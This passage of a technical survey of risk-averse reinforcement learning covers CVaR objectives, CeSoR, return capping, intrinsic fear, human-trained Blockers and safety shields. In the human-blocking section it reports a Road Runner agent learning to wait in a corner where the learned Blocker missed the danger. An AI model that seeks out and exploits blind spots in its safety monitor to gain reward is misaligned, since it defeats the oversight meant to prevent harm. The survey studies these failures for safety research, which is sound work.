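Choosing the right speed takes far fewer trips. A single crash in a sample of fewer than a million trips is enough to lower the estimated CVaR of fast driving below 9, and a sample of 60,000 trips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one crash. CVaR therefore makes better use of a few crashes than the mean does if the operator wants caution.

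CVaR is much more useful when the sample also includes outcomes from the tail. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) combines CVaR with a sampler that draws dangerous conditions more often and corrects for this with importance weights. In the earlier 300-trip test, where half the trips were icy, the tester would estimate the CVaR of fast driving at −40, give or take 5.

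This requires control over the conditions. Greenberg and colleagues argue that engineers often have this control, because they can adjust a simulator or choose the roads where they collect data. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that such control is unrealistic in many reinforcement-learning problems.

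### Plans that look worse midway

CVaR also causes difficulties when an agent makes several decisions in a row. In an example from Gagne and Dayan with a risk level of 10 percent, an agent's first move earns 2 with 90 percent probability and otherwise leads to a second decision. The agent can then take 0 for certain or choose a gamble that pays 1 with 90 percent probability and −2 otherwise.

| Second decision | CVaR of the whole plan, at the start | CVaR of what remains, midway |
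|---|---|---|
| Take 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

At the start, the outcomes that follow the second decision make up the entire worst tenth, so the agent should plan to take the gamble, which has the higher average. When the agent reaches that decision and applies the 10 percent level again, only the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes counts, and the agent abandons its plan. This reversal is called time inconsistency.

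One remedy is to commit to the original plan by adjusting the risk level along the way. In the example, the level rises from 10 to 100 percent after the unlucky first move. The agent is then less cautious than one that starts in the same place, which may surprise an operator.

Another remedy is nested CVaR, which works backwards from the last stage and, at each stage, takes the CVaR of the next stage's CVaR. It is consistent but can be extremely cautious. In an extended version of the example, a loss of 5 requires four unlucky events in a row, each with a probability of 10 percent. An agent using nested CVaR accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid this 1-in-10,000 chance.

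Gagne and Dayan also simulated the three approaches on a grid with lava along the bottom, at a risk level of 18 percent. The committed agent kept heading for its goal even in the row next to the lava. The agent that applied the risk level afresh turned back after a random move pushed it down a row, and the nested agent gave up at the start. An operator who asks for "CVaR at 18 percent" therefore has to specify which of the three approaches to use.

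### A faulty decomposition and its replacement

Reinforcement learning often relies on dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the end. This method doesn't work directly for the CVaR of the whole return, because the best action can depend on what has already happened. Chow and colleagues proposed adding the adjusted risk level to the state, and many later algorithms use the same idea.

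*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can return a suboptimal policy, however finely it divides the risk levels. The method correctly evaluates a policy that does not depend on the adjusted risk level. The error arises when it searches for the best policy. The search should fix the policy's actions before the adversary chooses the worst disturbance. The method reverses this order, so the policy can respond differently to each disturbance, which no real policy can do.

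In the simplest example, the risk level is 50 percent and an agent begins in one of two states with equal probability. One state always gives a reward of 10. In the other, the agent can take 0 or gamble on a 60 percent chance of 100 and a 40 percent chance of −50. Taking 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14, so the best CVaR is 0, but the decomposition gives 4. In a second example, the method selects an action with a calculated CVaR of 100 and a true CVaR of 0 instead of one with a true CVaR of 50. The loss from choosing the wrong action can be arbitrarily large.

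Godbout and Durand proved that when the method misjudges a policy's CVaR, it always overestimates it, which makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a problem in which the best policies for initial risk levels of 25, 50 and 75 percent need three different actions in the same state at the same adjusted level. A policy that chooses actions using only the state and adjusted level therefore can't be optimal for all three.

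The sound alternative, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, adds the running total of reward to the state. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so for a fixed target y, the agent minimises its average shortfall. The running total is all it needs to know about the past. A separate search finds the best target. In Gagne and Dayan's example, a target of 1 is optimal. At the second decision, taking 0 always leaves the agent 1 short, while the gamble leaves it 3 short a tenth of the time, or 0.3 on average. The agent therefore gambles, as planned.

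The original version gives the agent feedback only at the end of an episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards each step according to how much it reduces the shortfall. The method divides the running total into a grid, with a proven limit on the resulting error, and a single training run covers all risk levels. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that decisions about when to stop, such as when to sell an asset, need no running total if the payoff depends only on the current state and time.

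## Training a policy on its worst outcomes

Methods that track a running total are hard to apply to large problems, so researchers who train neural networks on CVaR mostly use a policy gradient. The resulting policy usually ignores the running total, which makes it simpler but not always optimal.

### The CVaR policy gradient

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient as follows. Let f(z) be the probability density of a return z under the current policy, and let v be the VaR at risk level α. Then

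CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ z f(z) dz,

where the integral covers all returns up to v. A small change in the policy's parameters changes the density of the bad returns and also moves v, so the gradient has two terms:

∇CVaR = (1/α) × [∫ z ∇f(z) dz + v f(v) ∇v].

The second term is awkward because ∇v is hard to calculate. But the share of returns below v is α by definition, so that share never changes:

∫ ∇f(z) dz + f(v) ∇v = 0.

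Using this to replace f(v)∇v gives

∇CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (z − v) ∇f(z) dz.

A similar formula holds for whole episodes. For a batch of N episodes, the estimate is

g = (1/(αN)) × Σ (Rᵢ − v̂) ∇log πᵢ,

where the sum includes only episodes with Rᵢ ≤ v̂. Here v̂ is the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of the batch, and ∇log πᵢ is the sum of ∇log π(a) over the actions in episode i.

An ordinary policy gradient can use any constant as its baseline, but the CVaR policy gradient has to use the VaR. Tamar and colleagues show that leaving out the VaR can make the error arbitrarily large.

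At a risk level of 1 percent, the estimate discards 99 of every 100 episodes. From a batch of 400, it keeps four. The best of those four determines v̂, so its own term is zero and at most three episodes contribute to the update. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that, under its assumptions, the squared relative error of a CVaR constraint is roughly proportional to 1/(αN), where α is the risk level and N is the number of episodes. Lowering the risk level from 5 percent to 1 percent therefore takes about five times as many episodes for the same precision.

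Tamar and colleagues tested their method on a version of Tetris that gave extra points for clearing several lines at once. At a risk level of 5 percent, with 1,000 games per update, the method lowered the average score but improved the worst games. The program learned to avoid deep wells, the narrow gaps that can earn many points when filled but make the stack dangerously high. At a risk level of 1 percent, with only 200 games per update, importance sampling more than doubled learning speed.

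### Blindness to success

The derivation assumes that returns vary continuously, so ties have zero probability. Greenberg and colleagues showed that ties can stop learning completely. Tamar and colleagues had thought ties mattered little in practice, because discrete scores had caused no trouble in Tetris and adding a tiny amount of random noise to each return would break any ties. Independent noise would make the gradient non-zero, but the noise would carry no information about which actions are better.

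Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty of 10,000 for a crash, the risk level is 1 percent, and a batch contains 400 fast trips and 400 slow ones. About 98 batches in 100 contain no crash. In those batches the eight worst trips are all slow ones that returned 9, so v̂ is 9, every term in the sum is zero, and the robot learns nothing. This is still better than the ordinary gradient, which would push it to drive fast. Most of the remaining batches contain one crash, which produces a gradient estimate of about −625 and pushes the robot strongly towards driving slowly.

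The result is worse for a robot that already drives fast on nearly every trip. If only 4 of the 800 trips are slow and none ends in a crash, v̂ is 10 and the slow trips are the worst in the batch, so the gradient makes driving slowly even less likely.

Greenberg and colleagues say that a policy has a tail barrier of width β if the worst fraction β of its episodes all have the same return. When β is larger than α, the episodes that the learner keeps normally all have a return of v̂, so their terms are zero. The learner also discards every better episode, so it never examines the strategies that could get it past the barrier, a problem that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

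The policy can escape only if a batch happens to contain so few of the tied episodes that v̂ rises above them. The probability of this happening in n updates is at most

n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

In the example, α is 5 percent, β is 25 percent and each batch has 400 episodes. Escape requires a batch with at most 20 tied episodes, when the expected number is 100. The probability of escape over a million updates is below 1 in 10 million. Larger batches make escape less likely because v̂ varies less from batch to batch.

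### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrate the problem in the Guarded Maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 percent of episodes and, when present, takes 32 points on average. This averages to a loss of 6.4 points per episode, which is less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long route. The short route therefore has a higher mean return but a lower CVaR at 5 percent.

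At first, about 70 percent of training episodes reached the target by the short route and 10 percent by the long one. The agent learned from the CVaR gradient to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch up to half of the episodes took the long route. The optimiser used none of these long-route episodes because none was among the worst 5 percent. The worst 5 percent were mostly episodes in which the agent met no guard but never found the target. They all had the same return, −32, so the gradient was zero in most updates, and the trained agent stayed away from both the guard and the target.

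| Training method | Mean return | CVaR at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional reinforcement learning with CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

Distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns after each action, failed in the same way. Starting from a policy trained on the mean return did not help either, because that policy already favoured the short route.

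### CeSoR

CeSoR (cross-entropy soft-risk), the method that Greenberg and colleagues propose, separates two reasons why an episode can go badly. The conditions may have been hard, or the agent may have acted poorly. A cautious agent should practise in hard conditions, but it also needs to learn from the episodes in which it handled them well. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw the conditions for N episodes. Typically a fifth come from the nominal distribution and the rest from a proposal distribution, which starts out identical to the nominal one.
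2. Give the nominal episodes a weight of 1 and the others their importance weights, limited to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Run the current policy in all of these conditions and record the returns.
4. Find the return at the edge of the worst fraction α of the nominal episodes, and the return at the edge of the worst 20 percent of the proposal's episodes. Take the higher of the two as a threshold.
5. Refit the proposal to the conditions of all episodes at or below that threshold, using the weights.
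6. Calculate a temporary risk level, α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α)m/(0.8M)), where m is the number of the current update and M is the total number of updates.
7. Update the policy with the weighted CVaR gradient at level α′, using the nominal episodes to estimate v̂.

Steps 4 and 5 are a version of the cross-entropy method in which the target changes as the policy improves. The nominal episodes keep the full range of conditions in the data, in case other conditions become dangerous later.

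Steps 6 and 7 deal with the blindness. In the maze, with 250 updates and a final risk level of 5 percent, α′ starts near 100 percent, falls to 52.5 percent after 100 updates and reaches 5 percent after 200. The learner therefore uses nearly all episodes early in training, including those in which it took the long route.

Neither part was enough on its own in the maze. With only the sampler, the agent did not learn from episodes on the long route. With only the gradual risk level, it learned from them but also became less cautious and preferred the short route. By the time the risk level was low enough to discourage this, the agent had stopped trying the long route. The full method made the guard more common in early updates, so the short route looked bad while the agent was still trying both.

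The limits on the weights keep the updates stable, but they would cause a large bias if the danger were very rare. If an event has a natural frequency of 1 in 10,000 and the sampler draws it half the time, its weight should be 0.0002. The lower limit would raise this to 0.2, 1,000 times the correct value.

### Driving and server allocation

In the driving game, the agent follows an erratic driver for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without colliding. The leader chooses a manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds and brakes hard with a probability of 0.002 each time. The agent's observations arrive 0.7 seconds late, to imitate human reaction time. At a risk level of 1 percent, CeSoR had a 28 percent lower CVaR cost than the other methods. Its agent kept a longer distance, accelerated and braked less often, and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained with the ordinary policy gradient had in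 testing. The plain CVaR gradient, which is meant to improve CVaR, had a worse CVaR than the ordinary gradient.

In the third benchmark, the agent rents servers to handle user requests, and the rate of requests occasionally doubles without warning. When trained with the ordinary gradient, the agent kept four servers and added more when needed. With the plain CVaR gradient, it kept eight at all times, and with CeSoR, it kept five and added more during a surge. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44 percent lower than the ordinary gradient's and 17 percent lower than the plain CVaR gradient's. Its average cost was only 7 percent higher than the ordinary gradient's.

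Greenberg and colleagues repeated the driving and server experiments, removing one half of CeSoR at a time. Both partial versions had a worse mean and CVaR than the full version.

### Learning without control over the conditions

CeSoR works only if engineers can choose the training conditions. Several later methods try to make use of the discarded episodes without that control.

Luo and colleagues argue that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. On an empty motorway, for example, a cautious driver and an ordinary one behave alike. Their policy is a mixture,

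π(a|s) = w(s)π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s))πⁿ(a|s).

The part πⁿ maximises the average return and can learn from all stored episodes. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and the weight w(s), which determines how often the agent uses π′ in state s. Because πⁿ leads the agent to higher returns early in training, fewer episodes tie for the lowest return.

To test this, they added random rewards averaging zero to one region of several simulated control tasks, so a cautious agent should avoid that region. In two running-robot tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, the mixture learned to run away from the noisy region, while a policy trained with the plain CVaR gradient never got far from the starting point. In a lunar-landing task with the noise on one side, the mixture earned about as much as a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient and landed more often on the side without noise.

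Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but cut any return above a cap down to the cap. The idea follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed target y,

y − (y − R)⁺ = min(R, y),

so minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising the average capped return. If the cap equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy, the policy with the highest average capped return also has the highest CVaR. Nobody knows that VaR in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the current policy's VaR and never lets it fall below a chosen minimum.

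In the maze, an episode on the long, safe route now counts for more than one spent wandering, so the agent can learn from it. Mead and colleagues made the Guarded Maze harder by penalizing every step the agent takes, instead of only the first 32. All six runs with return capping learned the safe route. None of the six runs with the plain CVaR gradient reached the target, and a stronger version based on PPO learned the safe route in only two of six runs.

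The method is sensitive to the minimum cap. In both mazes tested, a minimum equal to the theoretically correct value led the agent to take the short route, while a lower minimum worked. On the lunar lander, finding a suitable minimum required training an ordinary policy first.

Mead and colleagues also tested the mixture method on a lunar lander task in which landing on the noisy side earned 70 more points on average. The method learned the policy with the highest average return. This suggests that mixtures work poorly when caution and the average call for opposite actions, which is a serious weakness in a safety method. But the comparison may be unfair, because Mead and colleagues built the mixture with a policy they had already trained, and Luo and colleagues had found that this often gives poor results.

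A third method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α. Dynamic programming can compute VaR step by step, so a network can learn it from every step of every episode. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, January 2026) combines a VaR gradient of this kind with the CVaR gradient. Both gradients optimize CVaR, so combining them does not change the objective.

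Luo and Delage compared methods over ten runs each, on a maze, a lunar lander and a pendulum. In the maze, their method reliably learned the safe route, while return capping earned high returns but did not always choose that route. On the lunar lander, only their method landed on the quiet side nearly every time. It also had the highest CVaR on both the lander and the pendulum. They have not proved that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point, but they can fade it out during training.

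The ranking of these methods is less certain than the results suggest, because each team's method won in the comparison that team ran. Luo and Delage used only 20 episodes per update and left out the PPO updates that Mead and colleagues used with return capping. The teams agree, however, that the plain CVaR gradient fails in the mazes.

Two other methods get more from each episode by recalculating its value under different circumstances. Muni and colleagues replay each episode as if the agent had started with a different running total. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping*, from November 2026, applies to decisions such as when to exercise a financial option. The investor's choice does not affect the price, so a program can calculate from a single price history what every stopping time would have paid. This method had the highest average CVaR across 24 option-pricing tests, ahead of mixtures, return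 capping and quantile gradients. A robot cannot do the same calculation, because driving at a different speed would have changed the rest of the trip.

Most of these experiments use small networks. CeSoR's driving policy, for example, has one hidden layer of 32 units. Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective based on the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. This objective can make a model avoid its worst answers, but it gives no extra weight to dangerous prompts that are rare in the training data. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) instead trains a proposal distribution to produce low-reward outputs more often, so that the model gets more updates from rare failures.

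### How rare the benchmark dangers are

The dangers in these benchmarks are common compared with a failure of 1 in 100,000.

| Benchmark | Danger | Frequency | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded Maze | A guard is present | 20% of episodes | 5% |
| Driving game | The leader brakes hard | about 4% of episodes | 1% |
| Server allocation | Requests suddenly double | 1 in 72 episodes | 1% |
| Betting game (return capping) | The agent loses a bet | 20% of bets | 20% |
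| Lunar lander (all three later methods) | Random reward | every landing on the noisy side | 10–20% |

The figure for the driving game comes from 20 decisions per episode, each with a 0.2 percent chance of hard braking. In a batch of 400 nominal episodes, about 80 would include a guard, 16 hard braking and 5 or 6 a surge in requests. Each danger occurs in a larger share of episodes than the risk level, so the worst fraction of episodes can consist entirely of dangerous ones.

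Success on these benchmarks is good evidence that a method can make an agent cautious when its data include the danger. In batches of 400 episodes, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would appear in only about one batch in 250. CeSoR's driving agent trained on 200,000 episodes. If all of those episodes came from the nominal distribution, about two would contain such a failure.

Lowering the risk level to match the failure rate does not help. At a risk level of 1 in 100,000, the worst fraction of a batch of 100,000 episodes is a single episode. That episode sets v̂, so its term and the update are both zero. Having 100 episodes in the worst fraction would take 10 million episodes per update.

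If the risk level stays at 1 percent, CVaR behaves much like the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two move together exactly when crashes are rarer than the risk level and all other trips return the same amount. For the delivery robot, fast driving's CVaR of −40 is what the mean would be if the crash penalty were a million instead of 10,000. For failures this rare, CVaR acts like a larger crash penalty, and the robot still can't learn from that penalty until it crashes. Return capping does not remove the need for a crash, because with the cap at 9, every trip in a crash-free batch counts as 9 and the robot has no reason to prefer either speed.

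More common problems can also take the place of rare ones among a batch's worst outcomes. If traffic delays 5 percent of the robot's trips, the worst 1 percent of a crash-free batch will usually consist entirely of delayed trips. The CVaR gradient would then train the robot to reduce delays, perhaps by driving faster.

CeSoR's sampler could supply the missing failures if engineers let it control the right condition, but like OFFER, it has to encounter the danger first. In the driving game, emergency braking was common enough to appear in the first few batches. If the leader braked hard in only 1 of 100,000 episodes, those batches would probably contain no examples, and the sampler would have no data showing that hard braking should be more common.

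## Remembering danger and learning it without an accident

After a method such as CeSoR trains an agent to avoid a danger, the agent may forget the danger because its new data no longer include it. Engineers can reduce this forgetting by storing past failures separately from other experience. They can also supply knowledge of the danger from outside, which may let the agent learn to avoid it without having an accident.

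### How an agent forgets a danger

Suppose the delivery robot can see ice and, after a few crashes, has learned to drive slowly on it. It trains on a store of its last 100,000 trips. About ten of these are icy, and once the old crashes have dropped out of the store, all ten are slow trips that returned 9. The store now contains no fast trips on ice but many on dry roads, which returned 10. One neural network estimates the returns for both surfaces, so an update that raises the estimate for driving fast on dry roads may also raise the estimate for driving fast on ice. If that second estimate passes 9, the robot speeds up on ice and eventually crashes again.

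A robot that kept its estimates in a table would not forget in this way, because changing one entry does not change the others. For a network, unlimited storage does not solve the problem. Lipton and colleagues point out that even if the agent trains on everything it has ever experienced, the states it now avoids shrink to a tiny share of the data.

They demonstrate this with a simple game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands but dies if it falls off the edge. Their agent, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network), quickly learned to turn back before the edge. But with further training, it came to move uphill from every position and kept dying.

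Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (*Trial without Error*, 2017) measured how an agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted in the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and penalised the agent heavily for it. After the agent had mastered the game, this probability still varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

The agent chose its actions partly at random, which could also have caused the repeated mistakes. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues tested agents that always took their most probable action, and agents whose learning rate (the size of each update) was zero.

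| Choice of action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.0001 | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 |
| Partly random | 0 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning. Stopping the learning cut the rate of attempts by three quarters, and doing both eliminated them. This is strong evidence that forgetting was the main cause. But freezing an agent's learning is a limited remedy because it also prevents improvement, and an engineer who froze this agent at a bad moment would have kept a policy with a 0.3 probability of catastrophe.

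*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes similar forgetting in simulated cars that learned four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. Agents with room to store data from 1 million steps kept their first skill while its data remained in the store, and lost it as newer data took its place.

A trained system can also forget safety rules. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, trained a simulated robot arm to do several tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. With a standard constrained method, violations jumped when the task changed, even when the arm returned to a task it had already learned, although the rule about the mug stayed the same throughout. Coursey and colleagues' method penalises both violations and changes to the network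 parameters that mattered most in earlier tasks. It avoided the jumps, but it succeeded at only 14 percent of the tasks, compared with 85 percent for the standard method, so some of its safety may have come from doing very little.

Shen, Milani and colleagues found in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) that language models can forget skills even when the set of training problems never changes. If a model solves a problem on every attempt, the training method they studied gets no gradient from it, so nothing maintains the skill. They collected correct answers from a training run and trained new copies of the model on them, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons, and mixing in earlier answers reduced the forgetting. The skills were logic, mathematics and programming, so the result applies to remembering dangers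 only by analogy.

### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, keeps dangerous states in a separate store, where newer experience cannot displace them. This store stays small because catastrophes are rare. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last k states before it to the danger store and the episode's earlier states to a safe store. The number k is called the fear radius. A second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two stores and estimates F(s), the chance that state s leads to a catastrophe within k steps.

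Q-learning adjusts the estimated value of an action towards a target, which is normally the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from this target:

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The fear factor, λ, sets the size of the penalty and rises gradually from zero during training. If the next state is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. (This version of the formula leaves out the discount that Q-learning usually applies to later rewards.)

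In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. The fear radius mattered more in Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short radius, some agents still failed often, because the fear model gave a warning only five moves before the pole fell, too late to prevent the fall. A radius of 20 worked much better. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying stored catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did not improve on the ordinary agent. Early warning therefore seems to matter, as well as remembering past catastrophes.

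The results on Atari video games were more mixed. Intrinsic fear raised the score in all three games tested, and the agent lost fewer lives in Asteroids. In Seaquest, it lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have been trading lives for points, which would be a problem with the objective that remembering danger could not fix.

Even a perfect fear model can reduce the agent's reward, because the penalty changes the objective. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the best policy with the penalty earns at most λε less per step on average, where λ is the fear factor. With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and an ε of 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005. With the factor of 40 that they used in Adventure Seeker and the same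 ε, the limit is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee when the reward per step is at most 1.

An imperfect fear model adds a further loss. If the agent plans with its usual discount, this loss is of order

λ(V + ln(1/δ))/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of training examples, and V is the model's VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern it can fit. Doubling the examples halves the bound, provided that they resemble the states the agent now visits. But this is a bound on average reward. A fear model that is wrong about 1 state in 10,000 has a very small average error, and that state could be the icy corner where the robot crashes.

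Later methods use the danger model to correct actions as well as to adjust rewards. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a deliberately cautious danger model and prove an upper limit on the chance of failure at every stage of training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) apply the idea to simulated four-legged robots. Several networks predict whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps, and the program uses the most pessimistic predictions. It then makes the smallest change to the robot's planned action that keeps the predicted safety from dropping too fast. Like Lipton and colleagues, Ju, Peters and Arenz store failures separately, because falls become rare as the robot improves.

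The robots failed less often on rough ground and when pushed. Looking further ahead helped prevent falls that develop slowly, but it made the danger model harder to train and could make the robot too cautious. As with intrinsic fear, the model still needs some falls to learn from.

### Human blocking

A person can often recognise a catastrophe before it happens, so Saunders and colleagues used human judgement in place of accidents. Their method has three stages:

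1. A person watches every action the agent proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A classifier, the Blocker, trains on these decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it blocks some safe actions but misses as few catastrophic ones as possible.
3. The Blocker replaces the person and stays in place permanently, so the agent's forgetting no longer leads to accidents.

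The person supervising the agent needs no skill at the task but must be able to recognise a catastrophe in time to prevent it, and the task must be slow enough to interrupt. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, but a robot on ice may need to brake much earlier. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) addresses this by adding a learned model of the environment that predicts where the agent's actions will lead.

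After about four and a half hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the agent must not shoot its own barriers. In both games, an agent without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

The method was less successful in Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating that level than by moving on to the next. The first Blocker prevented most deaths until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting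 errors in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but did not eliminate deaths. Even a rare blind spot in a Blocker can therefore lead to frequent failures if the agent earns more reward by finding it.

The human time required is

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to check one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about four hours. The agent was still a beginner and attempted catastrophes often. After it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

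The human labour required is therefore inversely proportional to how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. If the delivery robot tried to drive fast on ice on 1 trip in 10,000, a person would have to watch 1.2 million trips to collect 120 examples. At ten minutes per trip, this would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, so the person sees more of them per hour.

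### A shared record of mistakes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes ShieldPPO, a program that lets an agent make each mistake once. It keeps a table of every combination of state and action that has led to a catastrophe. Before the agent acts, ShieldPPO sets the probability of any action listed for the current state to zero and rescales the other probabilities. Entries stay in the table, and a whole fleet of agents can share it.

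In tests on a grid where squares occasionally contain lava, ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other method did within 200 episodes. It was also the only method to learn the best route. Two versions of a method based on CVaR made fewer mistakes overall, but only because their agents hardly moved. Ten agents sharing a table learned the best route about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables.

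The table needs no prior knowledge of the dangers, but it assumes that states repeat exactly, that the table fits in memory, and that something can identify the action that caused each accident. Identifying that action is difficult because the decisive mistake may come long before the crash. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could investigate, as they do after aviation accidents. The amount of human work then depends on the number of distinct accidents, so it does not grow as each kind becomes rarer.

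Each entry in the table requires at least one accident. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind would have to cause harm before the table could prevent a repeat. The grid experiment also favoured a table, because the researchers designed it so that agents could not generalise from one mistake to another. Real roads never look exactly the same twice, so a fleet would need a network that recognises similar situations, and a network can miss dangers or forget them.

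### Shields built from a model

A formal shield can rule out a dangerous action that nobody has tried. It needs a precise safety rule and a model of how actions change the world. The shield computes the possible consequences of each available action and removes any action that could make a violation of the rule unavoidable.

Suppose the delivery robot can brake at 5 metres per second squared on dry ground but only 1 on ice. At 4 metres per second, its stopping distance is 1.6 metres on dry ground and 8 metres on ice. If the model includes the possibility of ice, the shield can limit the robot's speed whenever an obstacle is within 8 metres, even if the robot has never crashed.

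Shperberg and colleagues describe several versions. Some rely on a robot's known physics, and another uses an emulator to simulate each action a limited number of steps ahead. If the emulator simulates only two seconds ahead, it won't detect a crash that becomes unavoidable three seconds before impact. A related method learns its model from data, so it requires less prior knowledge, but errors in the model can cause errors in the shield.

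Most of the human work goes into writing the rule and building the model, so the work does not grow as catastrophes become rarer. Finding out which rare events the model must include can still be hard. If the engineers assume that the robot can always brake at 5 metres per second squared, the shield may fail to enforce the rule on ice, where the robot brakes more slowly.

### Asking for help

A mentor doesn't need to watch every action if the agent can tell when it needs advice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work. In each of T rounds, an agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs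 and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. A low average regret per round would not be enough, because small risks add up. If the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent takes a risk of 1 in 10,000 in each of 10,000 rounds, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

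No agent can guarantee safety without a mentor or some other source of knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", and the agent can't leave either. The agent can't tell the actions apart from its experience, and trying one to find out may be fatal.

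A mentor alone does not solve the problem either. The 2024 paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from the mentor's answers in another.

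With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The agent has to guess in about 900,000 rounds and guesses wrong in about half of them. In a version of the proof's example where a wrong guess has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result needs further assumptions:

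- **Local generalisation:** an action that the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. The difference in safety is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two situations.
- **A learnable mentor:** the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity than VC dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in a few places.
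- **Recognisable unfamiliarity:** the agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

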